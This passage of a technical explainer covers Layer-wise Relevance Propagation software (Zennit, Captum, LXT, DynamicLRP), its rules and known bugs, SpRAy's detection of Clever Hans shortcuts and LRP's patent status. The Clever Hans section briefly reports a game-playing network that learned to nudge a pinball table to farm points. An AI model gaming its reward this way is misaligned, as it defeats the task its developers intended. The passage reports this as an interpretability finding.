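4. It adds a tiny stabiliser to this output and divides the relevance by it, which gives 0.4.
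5. PyTorch passes 0.4 back through the modified weights, which gives 2.4 and −0.8. Multiplying by the inputs gives 4.8 and −0.8.
6. The hook overwrites the gradient with these two numbers, and the layer below receives them as its incoming relevance.

Zennit's arithmetic resembles Alber's code for iNNvestigate, but the user's network stays an ordinary PyTorch model, and removing the hooks restores its normal gradients. To write a new LRP rule, a developer mainly specifies how to change the weights and inputs and how to combine the results. Some rules briefly change the model's own weights during the backward pass, so Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* warns against running them on the same model in several threads at once.

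### Composites and attributors

A composite decides which rule each module gets, based on the module's type, name or position. `EpsilonGammaBox` makes these assignments:

| Part of the network | Treatment |
|---|---|
| First convolutional or fully connected layer | Box rule |
| Other convolutional layers | LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 |
| Other fully connected layers | LRP-ε |
| Activation functions | Pass relevance on unchanged |
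| Average pooling and explicit sums | Divide relevance in proportion to the inputs |
| Maximum pooling | Ordinary gradient, which already sends everything to the largest input |

Users can override single entries or write their own composite. For example, they can replace the box rule with LRP-flat, which divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs. Kohlbrenner and colleagues showed that using LRP-flat in more of the lower layers makes the heatmap coarser, so it marks the area the cat occupies instead of the pattern of its fur.

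If a composite has no rule for a module, Zennit uses that module's ordinary gradient. The resulting heatmap can mix relevance and gradients, so users with unusual networks should check which rule each layer received.

An attributor runs the forward and backward passes. The simplest, `Gradient`, computes an ordinary gradient, or LRP if the user adds a composite. With a composite, the SmoothGrad attributor produces a smoothed version of LRP. The occlusion attributor covers parts of the image and records the change in the score. It uses no gradients, so adding a composite has no effect.

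Zennit's short example on PyPI puts these parts together. It creates a VGG16 network with batch normalization, passes `EpsilonGammaBox` the bounds −3 and 3, and hands the network and the composite to `Gradient`. It then requests the relevance for class 0 of 1,000. The image and the network's weights are random, so the example demonstrates the commands but produces a meaningless heatmap. The backward pass starts with a relevance of 1 instead of the network's score, so the user has to multiply the result by the score to get shares of the score, as in the 2015 paper.

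### One function, two explanations

The PyPI example also includes a canonizer, which addresses a weakness of LRP. Two networks that compute the same function can get different explanations, because LRP depends on how the programmer divided the computation into layers.

Batch normalization is the most common cause. It subtracts a mean from a neuron's sum, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. In a trained network these four numbers are fixed, so the operation can merge with the linear layer before it:

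$$w' = \frac{\text{scale}}{\text{std}}\, w, \qquad b' = \frac{\text{scale}}{\text{std}}\,(b - \text{mean}) + \text{shift}$$

Suppose a layer with weight 2 and bias 1 precedes a normalization with mean 3, standard deviation 2, scale 4 and shift 1. The merged layer has weight 4/2 × 2 = 4 and bias 4/2 × (1 − 3) + 1 = −3. For an input of 2, the original two layers and the merged layer both output 5.

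The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 nevertheless assigns the input different relevance in the two versions. In the merged layer, the input contributes 8 and the bias −3. The rule ignores negative contributions, so the input gets all 5 units of relevance. In the separate version, the normalization doubles the first layer's output of 5 and subtracts 5. The rule ignores the subtraction and passes all 5 units to the first layer, where the input contributed 4 and the bias 1, so the input gets only 4.

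A canonizer removes this ambiguity by temporarily rewriting the network in a standard form. `SequentialMergeBatchNorm` finds each normalization that directly follows a linear layer, merges the two, and turns the normalization into an identity function. It restores the original weights afterwards, but if the user saves the model while the canonizer is active, the file will contain the modified weights. The canonizer finds neighbouring layers by the order in which the programmer assigned them to the model, so that order has to match the order they run in.

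ResNets need a further change because their skip connections are added back with a plain plus sign, which is not a module and so cannot have a hook. The ordinary gradient of an addition sends the full incoming value to both branches. If the branches contribute 3 and 1 and the relevance is 4, each branch would get 4, which doubles the total. Zennit's canonizer replaces the plus sign with a `Sum` module, and the composite then gives the branches 3 and 1.

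Anders and colleagues cite other studies for their claim that canonization measurably improves attributions, but they report no measurements of their own. Pahde (2023) worked out canonical forms for more complicated designs, including Relation Networks, which answer questions about how objects in a picture relate to each other. In Relation Networks, the normalization merges into the next layer.

In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, so several normalizations connect to several linear layers and can't be merged with them in the usual way. According to a GitHub issue, Zennit's results for DenseNet are incorrect without a canonizer, and using LRP-ε in the normalization layers would improve them slightly.

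### Captum and the other libraries

Anders and colleagues compare Zennit with four other Python libraries. They describe iNNvestigate as the closest to Zennit, because it also has a full set of LRP rules and can assign them to different layers. DeepExplain offers only LRP-ε and had not been maintained since August 2020. TorchRay has no LRP and had not been maintained since October 2019. Captum, a general explanation library for PyTorch, offers many methods that Zennit lacks, including LIME and several based on Shapley values. But they say its LRP implementation supports only LRP-ε and does not let users write rules or assign them to layers.

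The claim about Captum is wrong for the current version. According to its documentation in April 2026, Captum's *LRP* lets users set a rule for each layer, including rules they have written themselves. Layers without one get a default rule for their type. Captum also has more than one built-in rule. The source code of FoXAI, an explanation library built on Captum, imports both an ε rule and a γ rule from it, and a GitHub user discusses a third, for α = 1 and β = 0.

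Zennit still has practical advantages over Captum. A Zennit composite assigns rules across the network, whereas a Captum user has to attach them to layers one at a time. Anders and colleagues list canonizers only for Zennit. One GitHub user also found that Captum's table of supported layers lacked the three-dimensional convolutions used for video, added them, and was unsure whether the results meant anything.

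The comparison also lists PatternAttribution among iNNvestigate's methods, which is out of date because version 2.0 lacked it. Like the Python libraries, the R package innsight lets users assign rules by layer, with a choice of LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ for each layer type.

### Errors in the rules

Captum's rule for α = 1 and β = 0 also uses a shortcut that can change an explanation. The published rule keeps positive products of input and weight, but according to the user's report on GitHub, Captum keeps positive weights. The two are equivalent after a ReLU, because no input is negative. But rescaled pixels can be negative, and a negative input times a negative weight gives a positive product, which Captum's version would drop.

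A neuron with inputs −1 and 2 and weights −2 and 3 receives contributions of 2 and 6. If its relevance is 8, the inputs should get 2 and 6. A program that discards negative weights gives them 0 and 8. The heatmap would still look plausible, and the total would still be 8, so a conservation check would not reveal the error.

Zennit's developers corrected similar mistakes in their own code. According to Zennit's *Releases*, version 0.4.0 fixed the treatment of negative parameters in the rule for α = 1 and β = 0 and in the general αβ rule. Version 0.4.5 fixed the α = 1, β = 0 rule again, this time for negative inputs, and stopped biases from affecting LRP-flat. It also added tests for the rules in linear layers. Version 0.5.0 extended LRP-γ to negative inputs, which the original formula did not allow for.

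The correction for negative inputs matters most in the first layer, which some composites handle with the rule for α = 1 and β = 0. Published heatmaps made with an early version may therefore not be reproducible with the current one, so authors should report the version number too.

### Version 1.0.0 and its users

PyPI lists version 1.0.0, which Zennit's developers describe as under active development but "mostly stable". Zennit is released under the GNU Lesser General Public License, version 3 or later, which lets people use it in their own programs, including commercial ones. Unlike the LRP Toolbox's BSD licence, it requires anyone who distributes a changed version of the library to keep it under the same licence.

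Zennit's main technical requirement is that the model consist entirely of PyTorch modules, including its activation functions, as its *Getting started* explains. Many programmers call activations as plain functions and have to rewrite that code before using Zennit. Newer architectures cause further problems. One GitHub user got an error when applying a built-in composite to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and did not know which rules to use.

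In January 2026, Anders and colleagues cited 16 works that had used Zennit and named the subjects of 11, including medical image analysis, the study of walking patterns and neural network compression. At least ten of these 11 share an author with the Zennit paper, so the list provides little evidence of use outside the group. The developers also chose which works to cite, so the list does not show how many people use Zennit.

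PnPXAI, another explanation library, builds its LRP methods on Zennit, and tdhook adapts Zennit's code for its own rules. Zennit's release notes list nine first-time contributors between versions 0.4.0 and 0.5.1. Most of the changes, however, came from the account that hosts the repository, so the package's future depends heavily on one maintainer.

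## From single heatmaps to whole datasets and transformers, 2019 to 2026

A heatmap can show that a network relies on something odd, but only if someone looks at the right image. ImageNet has more than a million images, too many to inspect a heatmap for each. The older propagation rules also did not cover attention, the central operation in the transformers behind modern language models. Since 2019, researchers in Berlin and elsewhere have worked on both problems.

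### Grouping heatmaps by strategy

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019). SpRAy groups the attributions of many images, so a person needs to look at only a few from each group. If two images have relevance in similar places, the model has probably classified them by the same strategy.

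SpRAy usually handles one class at a time:

1. Compute an LRP attribution for every image in the class, then shrink the attributions to a common size and normalise them.
2. Link each attribution to its nearest neighbours, for example by Euclidean distance. The links form a similarity graph.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph. They indicate how many groups there are.
4. Run a clustering algorithm on the matching eigenvectors to assign each image to a cluster.
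5. Inspect the images in small, dense clusters that lie apart from the rest.

The matrix in step 3 is the graph Laplacian,

$$L = D - A$$

where A has a 1 for every linked pair and D holds each attribution's number of links on its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate groups. Suppose three attributions all have links to one another, and two more have a link only to each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. If one extra link joins the groups, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17. Only one is now zero, but the largest jump still comes after the second, which indicates two loosely connected groups. This jump is called an eigengap.

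Anders and colleagues divide the work among three programs. Zennit computes the attributions. CoRelAy runs the analysis as a pipeline of exchangeable steps and can save intermediate results, so a user can change the number of clusters without repeating the earlier steps. ViRelAy displays the results in a web browser, with one point per image and one colour per cluster. It usually places the points by t-SNE, which draws complex data in two dimensions and keeps similar items close together. The user selects points to see the images, their heatmaps or both overlaid, and can send colleagues a link to the selection.

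### Horses, copyright notices and aeroplanes

SpRAy's best-known example comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses very accurately, but for some photographs the network's relevance was on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was mostly in the lower left corner, on a line of text naming the picture's source.

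About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a notice, and the classifier had learned to rely on it. This is called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people. Standard accuracy tests did not reveal the problem because the test photographs carried the same notices.

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the explanation by editing images. Cutting out the notice made the Fisher vector classifier's confidence in "horse" much lower, but hardly affected the neural network. Pasting a notice onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps because they show directly what changes the prediction.

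Individual heatmaps had already revealed the notices. SpRAy then found four strategies for classifying the horse images: detecting horses with riders, notices in upright pictures, notices in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

SpRAy revealed that the neural network was using image padding as evidence for aeroplanes. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the borders, and in aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes without noticing the problem, but large eigengaps for the aeroplane class led them to it. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

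They also used LRP on a network that played the Atari game Pinball better than people do. After the network had trained for a long time, the heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. It had learned to nudge the table so that the ball kept rolling over a high-scoring switch. A real pinball machine would have registered a tilt and stopped this.

In 2026, Anders and colleagues recreated the horse analysis with their software. In ViRelAy, the points for "bird" formed one fairly even cloud, while those for "horse" included several small clusters away from the main group. The images in one of these clusters had a copyright notice at the bottom, and most of the relevance in their heatmaps was there. The other outlying clusters had slightly different notices. The demonstration shows how someone would use the software, but Anders and colleagues already knew what they would find.

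### A planted artefact

For a second check, Anders and colleagues added artefacts themselves. They paired each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with the previous one, which gave ten two-class problems. For each problem they trained a control network on the original images and a "poisoned" network on images in which half of one class had a 2 × 2 pixel grey box in the top left corner. They repeated this five times with different starting weights.

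For the accuracy test, they put the box on every test image of the other class. A network that had learned to rely on the box would give wrong answers. The poisoned networks did worse than the controls on all ten problems, so they had learned the shortcut.

The team then ran SpRAy and computed the tau score, which measures how cleanly a linear boundary can separate the clusters. The score should be higher for the poisoned networks, and it rose considerably in some of the ten problems, but not consistently.

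A low tau score therefore does not show that a model is free of artefacts. The test was also fairly favourable to SpRAy, because the box had the same appearance and position in every affected image, whereas real artefacts can vary in both. The score can help users decide which classes to examine first, but they should not skip the low-scoring ones. They also need to test suspicious features by adding or removing them, as with the Ferrari, because a separate cluster can reflect a legitimate strategy.

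### Removing artefacts and separating concepts

Anders, Weber and colleagues introduced the tau score in *Finding and removing Clever Hans* (2022), where they applied SpRAy to ImageNet at a scale of millions of images. They also examined face photographs from Adience and skin lesion images from ISIC 2019, and found biases and artefacts in the data. Their Class Artifact Compensation reduces a model's reliance on an artefact that the user identified. One version does this during training or fine-tuning, and another adds layers to a trained network to block the artefact's signal.

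A heatmap shows which pixels are relevant, but not which feature the network detected there. Relevance on a dog's head might come from its fur, its eyes or its shape. Concept relevance propagation, which extends Zennit, explains predictions in what BIFOLD calls the "concept space" of the network's higher layers. The user can restrict the backward pass to the neurons for one concept and get a separate heatmap for it. This can distinguish two strategies that use the same part of an image, but someone still has to work out what each group of neurons represents.

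### Why attention needed new rules

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. For each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies queries by keys to score how strongly each token should draw on the others. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses these weights to average the values:

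$$Z = \frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(Z), \qquad O = AV$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a key.

The older rules assume that a neuron adds up inputs multiplied by fixed weights. In attention, both factors in each product depend on the input, so a rule has to specify how to divide relevance between them. Softmax causes another difficulty because each output depends on all the scores. If every score is zero, the attention weights are still positive, but the scores make no contributions that could be used to divide the relevance.

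*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two solutions. CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues published in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values. It therefore assigns no relevance to the queries and keys that determined those weights.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, most of them at Fraunhofer HHI, split the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. For one output O, without the usual stabiliser, the rule is

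$$R_{A_i} = R_{V_i} = \frac{A_i V_i}{2O} R_O$$

The relevance of the attention weights then passes through the softmax to the scores:

$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i \left( R_{A_i} - A_i \sum_k R_{A_k} \right)$$

Suppose two tokens both have the value 4 and attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 3 + 1 = 4, and its relevance is also 4. CP-LRP assigns relevance of 3 and 1 to the two values. AttnLRP assigns them 1.5 and 0.5, and assigns the same amounts to the attention weights. The first score then gets Z₁ × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2) = 0, and the second also gets 0. This makes sense because moving attention between tokens with equal values would not change the output. But the 2 units of relevance that entered the softmax are lost, so conservation does not hold exactly at this step.

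Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers, and found it more faithful than the alternatives. It needs about as much computation as a single backward pass and also assigns relevance to neurons inside the model.

### LXT and the faster computation

The AttnLRP team released its code as LXT, short for "LRP eXplains Transformers". LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* describes the code as "heavily inspired by Zennit". LXT is a separate library, but the two can work together.

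LXT's original version replaces each operation with one that passes back relevance instead of the gradient. The newer version changes the backward pass at a few operations so that multiplying a neuron's activation by its gradient gives its relevance. It is much faster, and LXT's developers recommend it. They credit the technique to Arras and colleagues, who published it in 2025 in *Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*.

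This works because the program can pass back relevance divided by activation. The example neuron from the first section has inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −2, and an output and relevance of 4. The ratio at the output is 4/4 = 1. The ordinary gradient calculation multiplies this ratio by the weights, which gives 3 and −2. Multiplying these by the inputs gives 6 and −2, the LRP-0 result.

Linear layers therefore need no change. The softmax needs none either, because its ordinary gradient already gives AttnLRP's rule. At a product of two activations, halving the gradient splits the relevance equally between them. At an activation function, the output divided by the input replaces the derivative, so the relevance passes through unchanged.

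To explain a language model's next word, the user patches the model's code with one command, runs the model, and starts the backward pass from the chosen word's score. The user then multiplies each token's embedding values by their gradients and sums the products to get that token's relevance.

| Model family | Support and known problems |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT | Supported |
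| Qwen 3 | Relevance leans towards the first token |
| GPT-2 | Heatmap signs can flip |
| Vision transformers | Noisy heatmaps without extra rules |

LXT's *Quickstart* traces the GPT-2 problem to the model's scores, which are mostly negative. The relevances then add up to a negative number, so evidence for a word can appear as evidence against it. The developers suggest a contrastive explanation, which starts the backward pass with 1 for the chosen word and a small negative number for every other word. They say this works well but have no official benchmarks. For GPT-2 they also offer CP-LRP, which Arras and colleagues recommend.

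Explaining vision transformers with LRP requires Zennit, because LXT has no LRP-γ. The tutorial generates heatmaps for 15 combinations of γ values for the convolutional and linear layers, which the user then compares by eye. This is risky because the clearest heatmap may not be the most accurate.

### Rules for single operations

Each new model family requires more work on LXT, and new kinds of modules need new rules in Zennit. DynamicLRP, which Lee and Millan Arias (2025) present in *Always Keep Your Promises*, avoids this by applying rules to individual operations, such as additions and multiplications. It follows the record of operations that PyTorch keeps for computing gradients. A new architecture needs no new code if all its operations already have rules.

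That record lacks some values LRP needs. Dividing relevance between the two terms of a sum requires both terms, but PyTorch does not store them because the gradient of a sum does not depend on them. DynamicLRP postpones the division by creating a placeholder called a Promise, then continues back through the network until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the missing terms. It then divides the relevance between them.

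With rules for 47 operations, DynamicLRP covered 99.92% of 31,465 steps in 15 architectures. These included Whisper, which transcribes speech, and Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Lee and Millan Arias also tested faithfulness by comparing the effect of removing the most relevant pixels first with that of removing the least relevant first. On VGG, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and a specialised implementation 1.69, where higher is better. On vision transformers, the results were equivalent. In explaining answers to reading questions, DynamicLRP reached a top-1 attribution accuracy of 93.70% for RoBERTa-large and 95.06% for Flan-T5-large.

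An operation counts as covered if a rule exists for it, whether or not the rule is good. For sums, Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting relevance by absolute value. Bach and colleagues had warned against this kind of split in 2015 because it counts opposing evidence as support.

### Disagreement with leave-one-out

A simple way to measure a word's importance is to remove it and see how much the score changes. This leave-one-out test is slow because the model has to run again for every word. For a purely linear model, LRP gives the same numbers in one pass. You et al. investigated whether LRP still comes close to leave-one-out in transformers.

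They first showed that AttnLRP's equal split depends on the order of multiplication. For example, the product of 2, 3 and 4 is 24. A program that multiplies 2 by 3 first gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while one that multiplies 3 by 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

You et al. then trained a small image classifier that used attention without softmax, so they could change the order of multiplication without changing the predictions. The attributions for the two orders correlated at only 0.79, and their correlations with leave-one-out were close to zero.

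Softmax caused further errors. In BERT, a standard transformer for text, You and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which skips the softmax. The model classified short film reviews from SST and longer ones from IMDB as positive or negative. The last two columns show how well each method separated important from unimportant words in a removal test.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal test, SST | Removal test, IMDB |
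|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on SST, but hardly better on IMDB. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. You et al. suggest that AttnLRP's softmax rule, a linear approximation, misses the large change caused by removing a word.

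However, both LRP methods beat leave-one-out on the removal test. Leave-one-out removes only one word at a time, so if a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", removing just one may barely change the prediction. Low agreement with leave-one-out therefore does not by itself make an attribution wrong. The dependence on multiplication order is a more serious defect, because the same function should not have two explanations.

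As a remedy, You and colleagues propose, but did not test, treating a whole attention block as one unit during propagation, much as Zennit's canonizers merge batch normalization into the neighbouring layer.

### Using relevance to change answers

Allouche and Keshet use AttnLRP to influence a model's output in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026). Models that answer questions about images sometimes describe objects that are not there. They found that this often happens when the image tokens receive little relevance compared with the text. At each step of an answer, their method slightly adjusts the keys and values to give the image more relevance. It penalizes straying far from the model's original prediction, and discards the adjustment after the step.

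They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. Average accuracy rose from 79.83% to 87.89%, against 87% for the best rival method. In a captioning test, the share of sentences mentioning an object that wasn't in the picture fell from 52% to 42.7%. The captions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present, 72% instead of 75.2%, so part of the improvement may come from more cautious descriptions. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, the share of sentences mentioning absent objects fell from 25.6% to 21.2% while the captions covered slightly more of the objects present.

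### The patent on LRP

LRP is patented, and according to LXT's licence notice, people may use it free of charge only for personal and scientific purposes. The notice wrongly presents this limit as a consequence of LXT's three-clause BSD licence, whose standard text contains no such restriction.

The European Patent Office's record for *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Network* (2021) gives a filing date of 20 March 2015, almost four months before the first LRP paper appeared. The European patent was granted on 28 July 2021. The record also lists granted patents in Japan, South Korea, China, Canada, Russia and Brazil, but only an application in the United States.

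*Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Networks* (2018), the patent application, lists Bach, Binder and colleagues as inventors and the Fraunhofer society and TU Berlin as applicants. The claims cover passing relevance backwards through a network in general, and LRP-ε and LRP-αβ in particular. Patent offices often narrow claims before granting them, so the granted versions may cover less.

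The older packages' licences permit commercial use of their code, but permission to copy code does not always include the right to use a patented method. The LRP Toolbox's two-clause BSD licence does not mention patents. Zennit's licence builds on version 3 of the GNU General Public License, under which each contributor also licenses the patents needed to use its contribution. This covers LRP only if the patent's owners count as contributors to Zennit.

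A company that wants to use LRP in a product should therefore check which patents are in force where it operates, and ask Fraunhofer or TU Berlin for permission if necessary. The European patent can last until March 2035. Switching to Captum or DynamicLRP might not avoid the problem, because the patent concerns the method and not a particular program.
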